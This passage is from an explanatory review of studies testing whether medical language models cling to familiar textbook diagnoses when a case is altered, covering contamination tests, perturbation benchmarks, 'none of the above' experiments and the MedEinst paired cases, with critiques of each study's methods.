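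Medical writing as a whole may not favor classic patients, though. Textbooks and exam questions probably do, but journals often publish a case report because the patient was unusual. Outsiders can't easily count the classic and unusual cases in the training text of leading models, because developers mostly keep that text private.

Even for rare diseases, the effect of training text is hard to isolate. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) compared seven models' accuracy on ultra-rare and less rare diseases. The less rare diseases are also better known, so they probably appear more often in training text. The study couldn't measure that exposure, so it used the number of cases of each disease in its own collection as a substitute. Comparing only diseases with the same number of cases narrowed the accuracy gap only slightly, from 0.159 to 0.151. Case counts therefore explain very little of the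 gap, but exposure could explain more, since a disease with few case reports can still be covered at length in textbooks. The effect is even harder to isolate for atypical presentations of common diseases, because training text may cover the disease extensively but that presentation very little.

### Memorized questions

AI researchers usually measure a model's medical ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many benchmarks are public, so copies can end up in a model's training text, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model might have memorized a vignette and its answer. If someone then changes one finding in the vignette so that a different answer is correct, the model may still give the memorized one.

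The simplest way to check whether a model has seen a text is to give it the first half and compare its continuation with the real second half. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese medical fact-checking benchmark, did this with models including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and found negligible overlap. Its conclusion that the models had not seen the benchmark is a little too strong, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

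Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, had more control because they knew which questions the models had been further trained on. They deleted answer options from questions in MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and counted how often a model supplied the missing option exactly. Further training on MedQA raised the rate from 6.5% to 9.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 14.2% to 18.8% for gpt-oss-20B. These increases are direct evidence that models retain some of the text of benchmark questions they are trained on. Gpt-oss-20B's initial rate of 14.2% is harder to interpret, because its earlier training data may have included the questions, or the model may be good at guessing the missing option.

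Li and colleagues also point out that memorization can be useful. The medical model Meditron-7B reproduced some drug instructions and advice on patient care word for word, and a doctor might also know these by heart. Many of the other passages it reproduced were copies of the same website disclaimer.

In the newest test, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026, *From Small to Large*) showed models only the answer choices and asked them to write the hidden question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the result matched the original. Of the twelve models in the main analysis, Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions (26.8%), followed by GPT-5.6 Luna (25.9%), and the lowest rate was 9.3%. The other ten models were GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, Qwen 3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Maverick, Ministral 8B, Mistral Large 3, and MedGemma 4B and 27B.

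A match doesn't prove memorization. Given four tuberculosis drugs, someone who has never seen the question can guess that it is about treating tuberculosis. The models that reconstructed the most questions also answered the most questions correctly, which either contamination or general ability could explain.

On average, the models scored 7.4 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if memory caused the whole difference, it would add less than 2 points to the total score of a model that reconstructed a quarter of the questions. Every model's largest group of questions was the ones it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. Memorization of this kind therefore seems to explain only a small part of the scores, though a model may have seen a question that it can't reconstruct. The experiment also didn't alter any of the questions,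 so it can't show how often a model still gives a remembered answer after the case changes.

A perturbation test makes such changes. It alters a case or question and observes whether the answer changes as it should. In December 2025, the journal npj Digital Medicine published one that covered five benchmarks and eight language models of different sizes, some with a reasoning capability. The researchers checked three assumptions behind the use of exam scores:

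- The model applies knowledge and does not just recall an answer.
- It gives the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- It recognizes when none of the options is right.

All three assumptions failed. Larger models handled the changes better, while small ones tended to memorize even though they had retained the relevant knowledge. Every model had significant trouble when no option was right.

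The trouble with questions that have no correct option is probably the most relevant to look-alike cases, because a familiar diagnosis can remain on the list after the evidence for it is gone. Memorization is one possible cause, but a model trained on thousands of questions with exactly one right option may also have learned to expect one. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that removing all the answer choices lowered average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%.

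### An exact question or a general pattern

Luchins's volunteers reused a familiar method on a new problem rather than recalling an answer. A language model could likewise answer "heart attack" to a new vignette about an older smoker with chest pain and ST changes because thousands of similar descriptions had that diagnosis. A contamination test would not detect this, since the vignette is new.

Writing new test questions prevents a model from scoring well by recalling old ones, but it does not correct a tendency to give the textbook answer for every similar patient.

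*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no difference in accuracy between published questions and new ones written by experts. This is some evidence against contamination, but the paper acknowledges that the new questions test the same standard knowledge in different words. A model that relied on familiar patterns would therefore do equally well on both sets.

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues invented an organ, the Glianorex, and used language models to write textbooks and exam questions about it. A model can't have memorized facts about an organ that doesn't exist, so if it succeeds without the textbooks, it must be relying on something else, such as clues in how the questions are written. The method can expose that kind of pattern matching, but it can't measure how strongly a model favors a diagnosis of heart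 attack, because the Glianorex has no familiar diseases.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model may give the textbook answer because it lacks the knowledge that would change the diagnosis. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested this in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* by asking o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.2 3B about the same material in two ways.

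In the main tasks, a model received a short clinical text and a statement, then classified the statement as implied by the text ("entailment"), ruled out by it ("contradiction") or left open ("neutral"). In the knowledge checks, it classified a sentence stating the key fact as true or false. For example, one text described a patient with severe kidney disease taking a high dose of the diabetes drug metformin. The statement in the main task was that the patient would benefit in several ways, and the sentence in the knowledge check was that the dose was unsafe because of the patient's kidney disease.

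| Task | Main task accuracy | Knowledge check accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Does the result show that the treatment works? | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Do the drug, dose and patient fit together? | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Do the findings support the stated diagnosis? | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| How serious is the risk? | 0.09 | 0.86 |

These are averages of the paper's results for each model, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The overall average on the main tasks is 0.21, not the 0.25 reported in the abstract.

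Two of the items resemble errors that doctors make. In one, a woman has fever, pain in her side, pain when urinating and bacteria in her urine, but her physician blames a pulled muscle. Some responses acknowledged the evidence for a urinary infection but still deferred to the physician. In the other, a man has months of crusty nasal congestion, fatigue and muscle pain. The models failed to recognize that he needed urgent evaluation for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels.

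The results suggest that missing knowledge is not the main cause, at least in the five larger models. Llama 3.2 3B did noticeably worse on most of the knowledge checks. A model could still pass a knowledge check, which identifies the relevant fact, but fail the main task because it overlooked that fact in the vignette or gave it too little weight.

Jullien and colleagues go further and conclude that the models' architecture leaves them without the structured internal representations needed to combine facts. That doesn't follow from the experiment, which didn't compare architectures or look inside any model, and had only ten items per task. The two formats also differ in difficulty, since random guessing would score 0.50 on the knowledge checks and 0.33 on the main tasks.

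The main-task average is well below random guessing, which suggests the scoring may be part of the problem. Under the paper's definition, a text and a statement contradict each other only if they can't both be true. An unsafe dose of metformin might still lower a patient's blood sugar, so "neutral" is a defensible answer, but the answer key lists "contradiction". The key also lists "contradiction" for the task about whether a treatment works, yet the paper's discussion describes a "neutral" response as correct. Some responses to the metformin item also matched the key, which is hard to explain if the architecture can't combine the facts at all.

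### Whether the decisive finding registers

The earlier odds example suggests a way to distinguish a finding that has no effect from one that has too little effect. Suppose a model's odds of dissection against heart attack start at 1 to 200, which has a natural logarithm of about −5.3. A weak pulse that is 20 times more likely in dissection than in heart attack should add ln 20, or about 3.0, and bring the log odds to −2.3. If the log odds stay at −5.3, the pulse had no effect, and if they rise only to −4.3, it had too little effect. If they reach −2.3, the model weighed the pulse correctly but will still answer "heart attack" because the odds still favor it.

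Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, made measurements of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OpenBioLLM-8B, MedGemma-4B, BioMistral-7B and Llama3-Med42-8B. They split each case into separate findings, showed the model different combinations, and recorded the margin, which is the log-probability of one diagnosis minus that of its closest rival. They then calculated whether findings had a joint effect beyond their separate ones. For findings A and B, this is:

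interaction = margin(A and B) − margin(A) − margin(B) + margin(neither)

Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions and judged 111 clinically valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid ones came from a group of 20 that the audit had flagged because an absent finding seemed to raise support for a diagnosis. For instance, "no recent travel" seemed to raise support for asthma and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder). The sample was chosen to include suspicious interactions, so these counts don't measure how common the problem is.

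One result looks more like a textbook answer. A family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, is relevant to diagnosing it, but naming the disease had a very large effect. Removing the phrase from one case lowered Qwen's margin by 9.50 but didn't change the diagnosis. Removing it lowered BioMistral's margin by 6.13 and changed the diagnosis. Liao and colleagues didn't compare the margins with how much each finding should count, and they caution that the margins are not calibrated probabilities. Their audit therefore can't show whether a model gives a decisive finding too little weight overall.

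Direct evidence requires looking at the numbers inside the model. Researchers can do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the model, even if its answer doesn't reflect it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 short cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a drug interaction or a heart emergency. The model flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45%) in its answers. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, a linear probe would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

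The paper describes this as a 53-point gap between internal knowledge and behavior, but the two percentages measure different things. The cases also came from two sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source would rank a hazardous case above a harmless one about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Part of what the probe detects may therefore be writing style rather than medical knowledge.

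Basu and colleagues also tried to correct the answers by changing the model's internal numbers. Their best attempt on Qwen fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but undid 4 of the 65 correct detections. If the model does contain the right information, getting it into the answer is evidently difficult.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested how well models answer questions about chest X-rays, including questions about pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Two models detected almost none of the pneumothorax cases, but probes could still find traces of the condition inside them, scoring 0.72 to 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In Qwen, one of the failing models, the signal was strongest in the first layer and faded toward the output. In Lingshu and MedGemma, which could detect pneumothorax, it was strongest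 in the later layers.

This is the clearest sign that a finding can register in a model without changing the answer. But an X-ray is a very different input from a written vignette, and neither this study nor the triage one used look-alike cases. It is therefore an inference that their results apply to a model that answers "heart attack" when a vignette mentions a weak pulse.

### When the common disease is a reasonable answer

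"Heart attack" may also be the correct answer to the test question. In the odds example, heart attack is still the most likely diagnosis despite the weak pulse, so if the question is which diagnosis is most likely, marking "heart attack" wrong would penalize a correct answer. To avoid this, the test writer needs to include a finding strong enough to reverse the odds or ask what the doctor should do next.

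In an item from Jullien and colleagues, a woman has a mild fever and pain over one kidney, and the statement says that pneumonia is "ruled out". One response described pneumonia as unlikely and accepted the statement. Favoring a kidney infection is sensible, but treating an unlikely disease as excluded can lead a doctor not to order a scan to check for it.

When a model favors a common disease, it is hard to tell whether it is using probabilities reasonably or reflecting skewed training text, because common diseases also tend to be written about more. The difference should show in diseases that are more common in writing than among patients. Aortic dissection is probably one of these, since examiners often ask about it but it is rare in emergency departments. A model that had only learned how often each disease appears in exam questions might diagnose dissection too often.

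## Test questions that block the familiar answer

A model that answers "heart attack" may only be choosing the more likely disease. A question writer can rule out this explanation by removing the familiar answer from the options or by adding a fact to the vignette that makes that answer impossible. A wrong choice is then definitely a mistake rather than a reasonable guess, though the reason for it may remain unclear. Researchers have tried both methods, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025.

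### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

Perturbation tests include both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. Adding a weak pulse to a vignette about chest pain may change what the doctor should do next. Adding extra spaces or rewriting the vignette in a chattier style should not change the answer. A model can do well on one kind of edit and badly on the other. For example, a program that answered "heart attack" to every vignette would give the same answer when the spacing changed but would miss every dissection.

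*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests edits that should make no difference. The researchers assembled 800 texts from cancer patients' summaries and questions, medical posts on Reddit, and exam-style vignettes. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added hedges such as "maybe" or exclamations such as "wow", or turned a vignette into a conversation between two AI agents or a summary of that conversation. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Palmyra-Med 70B then answered three yes-or-no questions about each text: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Thirty-six medical students answered the same questions.

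The models recommended home care much less often than the students did, and they recommended tests and referrals more often. Gourabathina and colleagues also conclude that edits to gender and style affected the models more than the students, while conversations and summaries affected the students more.

The conclusion about gender and style is weaker than it looks because it rests on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the edited one. A model that ordered tests for every patient would score zero despite being perfectly stable, because its answers never vary. The models answered "no" to home care and "yes" to resources almost every time, so they would probably have scored low even if the edits had no effect.

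Some of the edits also change the clinical evidence. A patient who reports "maybe" having chest pain gives weaker evidence than one who reports having it. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the conversations and summaries may also have obscured clinical information.

An earlier test, *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024), used edits meant to mislead the model without changing the correct answer. One copy of GPT-4 rewrote exam questions until another copy got them wrong. One question described a six-year-old boy with jaundice, anemia, bone pain and curved red blood cells, and GPT-4 correctly chose sickle cell disease. The first copy then added that the family was poor, used herbal remedies, came from a region where hemoglobin C (another inherited blood abnormality) is more common, and had another child with alpha-thalassemia. GPT-4 changed its answer to hemoglobin C.

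The added details misled GPT-4 much as an old prostate cancer operation misled medical students in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment. However, ancestry and family history are evidence about inherited diseases, so GPT-4 had some reason to consider hemoglobin C more likely, but it was wrong to give them more weight than the evidence from the blood cells.

### Removing the correct option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers", leaving the vignettes unchanged. A clinician then checked whether this was the right answer to each new question, and 68 questions passed.

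The check matters because removing the best option can make the second-best one defensible. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about what to call an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. Without "a fetus" in the list, "an embryo" is a reasonable choice.

| Model | Correct on the 68 original questions | Correct after the change | Drop in percentage points |
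|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (93%) | 57 (84%) | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 (96%) | 54 (79%) | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 42 (62%) | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (93%) | 40 (59%) | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85%) | 33 (49%) | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (81%) | 29 (43%) | 38 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text matches the drops for Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to the wrong models. The confidence intervals are also doubtful, since every bound is a multiple of 1/74, as if the calculation had used 74 questions.

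The two models that lost the least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues told all six models to reason step by step, so that instruction alone didn't prevent larger losses in the other four. DeepSeek-R1's loss of six questions is close to the smallest that a test of this size could distinguish from chance.

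Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. On this view, a lower score on the altered version suggests the model was matching patterns.

### Are the models just reluctant to answer "none"?

Another possible explanation is that a model may work out the right diagnosis, fail to find it on the list, and choose the closest option because "none of the other answers" is seldom correct in exams. People do something similar. Tam and colleagues cite a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Few teachers would conclude from that drop that their students couldn't reason.

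*None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) introduced the method that Bedi and colleagues adapted. With this method, GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general exam questions with four options each, fell from 66% to 9%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the correct option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also suspected this kind of avoidance, and suggest that models learn during training that a "none of the others" option is less likely to be right than the other options.

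The study also compared public questions with a private set that could not have leaked into the training text. Blocking the familiar answer cut accuracy by an average of 57% of the original score on the public questions and 50% on the private ones, across models including o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1-70B. The two sets differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison is rough, but if models were mainly recalling memorized questions, most of the drop should have disappeared on the private set.

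Tam and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 28 models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores fell by 30% to 50% when "none of the above" was correct, but stayed close to normal when it was one of the wrong options. Evidently, the presence of the phrase alone didn't lower scores much. But a model that never chose "none of the above" would produce the same pattern, so this result can't rule out a bias against that option.

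Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions in which "none of the above" was sometimes right. With their better training method, its score rose from 29% to 58% on questions where "none" was correct and barely changed on ordinary questions (63% to 64%). But its score fell from 64% to 55% when "none" was a wrong option. The training seems mostly to have made the model more likely to choose "none", even when that was wrong, and this seems to have been enough to close most of the gap between ordinary questions and those where "none" was correct.

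The wording of the correct option also affects scores. Without special training, Llama 8B scored 32% when that option read "None of the above" and only 13% when it read "Answer not found". The two phrases mean almost the same thing in an exam, so a model that had worked out the answer and found it missing should score about the same with either.

The most useful evidence for medical questions comes from a larger benchmark, *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026), in which 11 models answered the same questions in seven versions. One version showed no options, and another replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options". The table shows results for six of the models on 1,259 MedQA questions.

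| Model | Standard question | No options shown | Correct option removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 94.4% | 90.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.8% | 89.6% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.4% | 88.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.1% | 83.1% | 41.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 65.7% | 73.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.5% | 67.5% | 11.1% |

With the correct option removed, Llama 3.3 70B scored 41.7% in Cocchieri and colleagues' study, almost the same as the 43% that Bedi and colleagues measured. The agreement is reassuring because the two studies have different weaknesses. Bedi and colleagues used only 68 questions, those that a clinician had passed out of 100. Cocchieri and colleagues kept nearly all of MedQA's 1,273 test questions, so some of the "wrong" answers in their study are probably defensible second choices.

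GPT-5-mini could usually produce the right answer without seeing any options. For at least 17.7% of the questions (90.1% minus 72.4%), it was right unaided but wrong when the list lacked the answer. Missing knowledge can't explain those errors. (Other language models graded the free-text answers, but a human check of the grading suggests that their mistakes would move this figure by only a point or two.)

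Cocchieri and colleagues also hid the question and showed models only the options. Without a vignette, a model's choice depends on clues in the options and any tendency to favor certain answers. In the version where "none" was always correct, random guessing would have scored 25%. GPT-OSS-120B scored 14.5%, GPT-5-mini 3.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8%.

The models that avoided "none" most in this test also lost the most when they could see the full question. Gemini lost 33 points, GPT-5-mini 22 and GPT-OSS-120B 19. The same order appears in the benchmark's two other question sets. Three models are too few to prove much, and the instruction to recall the answer from memory may have steered them away from "none". But together with the training experiment, the pattern suggests that reluctance to choose "none" causes a large part of the drop.

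The drop is still a concern, because a doctor who gives a model four possible diagnoses and asks which is right could get a confident choice when the patient has a fifth disease. But the answer-removal test doesn't measure the error that look-alike cases cause. It uses ordinary exam vignettes, so a model could fail it and still recognize an atypical patient if nobody gave it a list.

### Consistency across seven versions

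Cocchieri and colleagues designed ReMedQA mainly to measure whether a model answers consistently. Besides the standard, free-text and "none" versions, they used four others, which moved the correct option to last place, removed the letters from the options, replaced the letters with Roman numerals, or asked for the three wrong options instead of the right one. They counted how often a model was right in all seven versions, and how often it gave the same answer in all seven, right or wrong.

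GPT-5-mini averaged 89.8% accuracy on MedQA, but it was right in all seven versions for only 65.9% of the questions and gave the same answer throughout for 68.2%. Cocchieri and colleagues rightly conclude that high accuracy hides low reliability, but most of the inconsistency comes from the "none" version. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4% on that version, which limits how often it could be right in all seven. Without it, the model was right throughout for 81.9% of the questions and gave the same answer throughout for 86.7%. Changes such as Roman numerals therefore account for much less of the inconsistency.

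Extra medical training had a mixed effect. The benchmark includes three small models with medical training and the general models they were built from. All three medical models were more likely than their general counterparts to answer a question correctly in every version when the "none" version was excluded, but two of the three did worse when it was included. MedGemma 4B, for example, beat Gemma 3 4B by 13 points on standard MedQA questions but scored less than half as much when the correct option was missing. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may train a model to answer as if one of the options is always correct.

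### The patient without a brain

Other researchers have changed the patient instead of the options. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 multiple-choice questions intended to produce the Einstellung effect in language models. They named the set mARC-QA. Each question defeats the expected answer in at least one of three ways:

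- The vignette contains a familiar cue and a fact that rules out the usual conclusion.
- The vignette lacks something the doctor needs to know, so the right choice is to seek more information before acting. (This choice appears among the options in 53 of the questions.)
- A measurement is near the usual cutoff for treatment, but something about the patient means the cutoff doesn't apply. To give an invented example, a blood oxygen level of 88% normally calls for action, but it may be the everyday level of a patient with severe lung disease.

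In the paper's main example of the first method, a lethargic patient is taking an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Doctors learn to worry about brain bleeds in such patients, but this patient is described as having no brain. That fact has a likelihood ratio of zero for a brain bleed, so the odds of one are zero however common brain bleeds are in patients on these drugs. The correct choice is to ask for more history, since the lethargy may be long-standing.

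GPT-4o's incorrect answer cited an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as a reason a bleed was still possible. A patient without a brain could hardly have a normal EEG, so the abnormal result is no evidence of bleeding.

The question is slightly weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They treat bleeding inside the skull as impossible, but a patient who is alive and lethargic must have at least a brain stem, and blood can also collect between the skull and the brain. A cautious doctor might reasonably want to exclude a bleed, although GPT-4o's argument from the EEG would still be a bad one.

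Some of the other errors are harder to defend. One question involves a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 proposed measuring the pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. In another question, about a patient who seems unconscious, GPT-4o failed to choose the obvious first step of trying to wake them.

Five physicians averaged 66% on the 100 questions. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 (50%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (50%) and o1 (48%), and most of the others scored lower. The medical models MedAlpaca and Meditron scored close to zero, largely because their answers were off topic, so their scores are not evidence of an Einstellung effect. The models tended to be more confident than their accuracy justified.

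Kim and colleagues report that the physicians' lead over every model was statistically significant, but only five physicians took the test, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. The reported standard error of their average is 5.3 points. If this reflects the differences among the five, a 95% interval for physicians in general would run from about 51% to 81%, which just includes DeepSeek-R1's score. The physicians also had only two hours for the whole test, or 72 seconds per question, and might have done better with more time.

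A second concern is that Kim and colleagues wrote the questions with the suspected weaknesses of language models in mind, so the test's design accounts for part of the physicians' lead. As a safeguard, they kept a question only if at least two of three physicians on a panel thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate. They acknowledge that this shows the content is sensible but doesn't show that the questions measure the Einstellung effect. That would require a second version of each question without the obstacle. If GPT-4o answered that version correctly but gave the same familiar diagnosis when the obstacle was present, the familiar pattern would be the likely cause of the error.

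Kim and colleagues checked whether bad questions could explain the results. They examined how DeepSeek-R1 did over 15 runs on the 20 questions that at least three of the five physicians had missed. It was consistently right on nine, consistently wrong on eight and inconsistent on three. They argue that if the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, both people and models should have answered inconsistently.

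The argument works for ambiguous questions but not for wrong answer keys. If a question's official answer were wrong, competent physicians and a competent model would both choose the true answer and be marked wrong. Any such errors would be among the eight questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues inspected these and found no systematic flaw, but an outside reviewer who hadn't seen the official answers would have been a better judge.

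Results on the same 20 questions also suggest that models don't simply have a weaker version of human judgment. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51% on them, almost exactly its score on the whole test, while the physicians scored 36% on them and 73% on the rest. Whatever made these questions hard for the physicians apparently had little effect on the model's score. Kim and colleagues found that on the nine questions DeepSeek-R1 reliably got right, it had followed constraints in the vignette that most of the physicians had not.

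### Altered ethics puzzles

The questions in mARC-QA were new. For *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, Soffer, Sorin and colleagues (2025) instead altered puzzles that had probably appeared many times in a model's training data. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where some of the researchers work, describes two of them.

One test question is based on the "Surgeon's Dilemma", a riddle in which a boy and his father are in a car accident and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. Many people are puzzled because they don't consider that the surgeon could be the boy's mother. Soffer and colleagues changed the story to state that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

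The other example is closer to medical practice. In the classic case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the question is whether doctors may override them. In the altered case, the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overriding them as if they had refused.

In both cases the edit should change the answer, because the original one no longer makes sense. The failures are therefore clearer evidence that a model is repeating a familiar answer than failures on the answer-removal test, where the original answer can't be chosen. However, Mount Sinai describes the models only as commercially available and reports that "some" or "many" of them failed, so the examples show that the error happens, but not how often or in which models. The surgeon puzzle has also circulated since the 1970s, so the models may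 have memorized it. If so, the result may not apply to a new patient who merely resembles a textbook case.

Kim and colleagues describe their models' errors as an Einstellung effect, and the errors on the ethics puzzles could be described the same way. These errors resemble human ones but may well have a different cause. In the chess experiments, skilled players were vulnerable mainly when the familiar move was good enough, whereas these models gave the familiar answer even when the text plainly ruled it out.

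### Results from newer models

These results can't show how later models would do. GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the ReMedQA comparison, came out in August 2025, and Cocchieri and colleagues ran it at a low reasoning setting to save money. Its performance might have dropped less with more reasoning, since the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the smallest drops in Bedi and colleagues' test. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether newer reasoning models can overcome the problem.

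*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday cause and effect. GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%, compared with 71% for people. Both people and models often made mistakes when the questions were changed slightly. The questions weren't medical, and the people weren't experts judging cases in their own field, so the result is weak evidence about whether GPT-5.2 would beat a physician on a look-alike case. But it shows that sensitivity to small changes is not by itself a sign that a model reasons worse than people do.

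*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* tested the model on ordinary, unaltered internal medicine exam questions. Reviewers sorted its 46 wrong answers by type of error. They found premature closure only in the faster Instant mode and anchoring only in the Thinking mode, which reasons for longer. There were only a few errors of each type, and many answers showed several biases from which the reviewers had to choose one, so these results don't establish that longer reasoning replaces one bias with another. A reviewer who labels an answer "anchoring" also infers the cause from the text of the answer. Testing that inference would require changing the finding that supposedly anchored the model and seeing whether the answer changed.

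## Paired cases in which one change alters the diagnosis

Paired tests give a model two nearly identical cases with different correct diagnoses, whereas Kim and colleagues' questions had no second version. A model that gets the first case right but repeats its diagnosis for the second probably gave too little weight, or none, to the finding that changed.

### How MedEinst makes its pairs

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 such pairs covering 49 diseases. They took their patients from DDXPlus, a public collection of computer-generated cases, and made the pairs in four steps:

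1. They started with 226,814 patients and kept those for whom DDXPlus gave the correct diagnosis and its closest rival almost the same probability, less than half a percentage point apart.
2. A language model turned each patient's list of findings into a first-person account.
3. A language model found the phrase that most favored the original disease over the rival, chose a finding of similar weight from DDXPlus's list for the rival, and rewrote that one sentence. The rival became the correct diagnosis.
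4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the altered case. The pair stayed in if at least two of them judged the new diagnosis to be plausible and likely.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden stabbing chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, with a racing heart and low blood oxygen, and a family member has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the original case, he has had a pneumothorax before, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that usually forms in the leg, and the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, in which a clot travels to the lungs. The baseline model, presumably Qwen3-32B, diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

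The answer key is reasonable, since an earlier clot makes another much more likely. But an earlier clot doesn't rule out a pneumothorax, and a doctor would want to check for both. The review in step 4 can't show which is more likely, because the models were asked only whether the new diagnosis was likely, not whether it was more likely than the old one.

Four physicians then checked a sample of 1,500 pairs against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether both cases were plausible and whether the diagnoses were appropriate. Chen and colleagues report that 96.1% of the pairs were valid, meaning they met all seven. That can't be right, because only 94.3% met the criterion that pairs failed most often. If 96.1% is the average pass rate across the criteria, the share that met all seven could be anywhere from 73% to 94%. Physicians did not review the other 3,883 pairs.

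### Counting the answers

Chen and colleagues use three measures:

baseline accuracy = original cases right ÷ all pairs

robust accuracy = pairs with both cases right ÷ all pairs

bias trap rate = pairs with the original right and the old diagnosis repeated ÷ original cases right

GPT-5 correctly diagnosed about 2,923 of the 5,383 original cases, a baseline accuracy of 54.30%. It repeated the old diagnosis for about 1,516 of their altered partners, a bias trap rate of 51.87%. It diagnosed both cases correctly in 849 pairs, a robust accuracy of 15.78%. It gave a different wrong diagnosis for the remaining 558 or so altered cases.

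| Model | Original cases right | Partner: old diagnosis repeated | Partner: right | Partner: other error | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,923 | 1,516 | 849 | 558 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2,884 | 1,756 | 591 | 537 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,266 | 974 | 665 | 627 | 43% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 but made other errors more often, so it was no better at reaching the new diagnosis. Each got about 29% of the altered cases right, compared with 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

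No physicians took the test, so there is no human score to compare with these rates. The medical students in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment did much worse when a vignette contained one misleading detail, so doctors would probably misdiagnose some of the altered cases too.

### Were the original cases textbook cases?

Chen and colleagues define the original case as a typical presentation, but they first selected patients with two almost equally likely diagnoses. If DDXPlus's probabilities are realistic, even an excellent doctor could only guess between the two and would be right about half the time. GPT-5's baseline accuracy of 54% is close to that.

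Guessing at random between the same two diseases on every case would give a bias trap rate of 50%, so GPT-5's 52% is weaker evidence that it stuck to the old diagnosis than it first appears. A better measure counts only the altered cases in which the model named either the old or the new diagnosis. In those cases, all three models favored the old one. GPT-5 chose it 64% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%.

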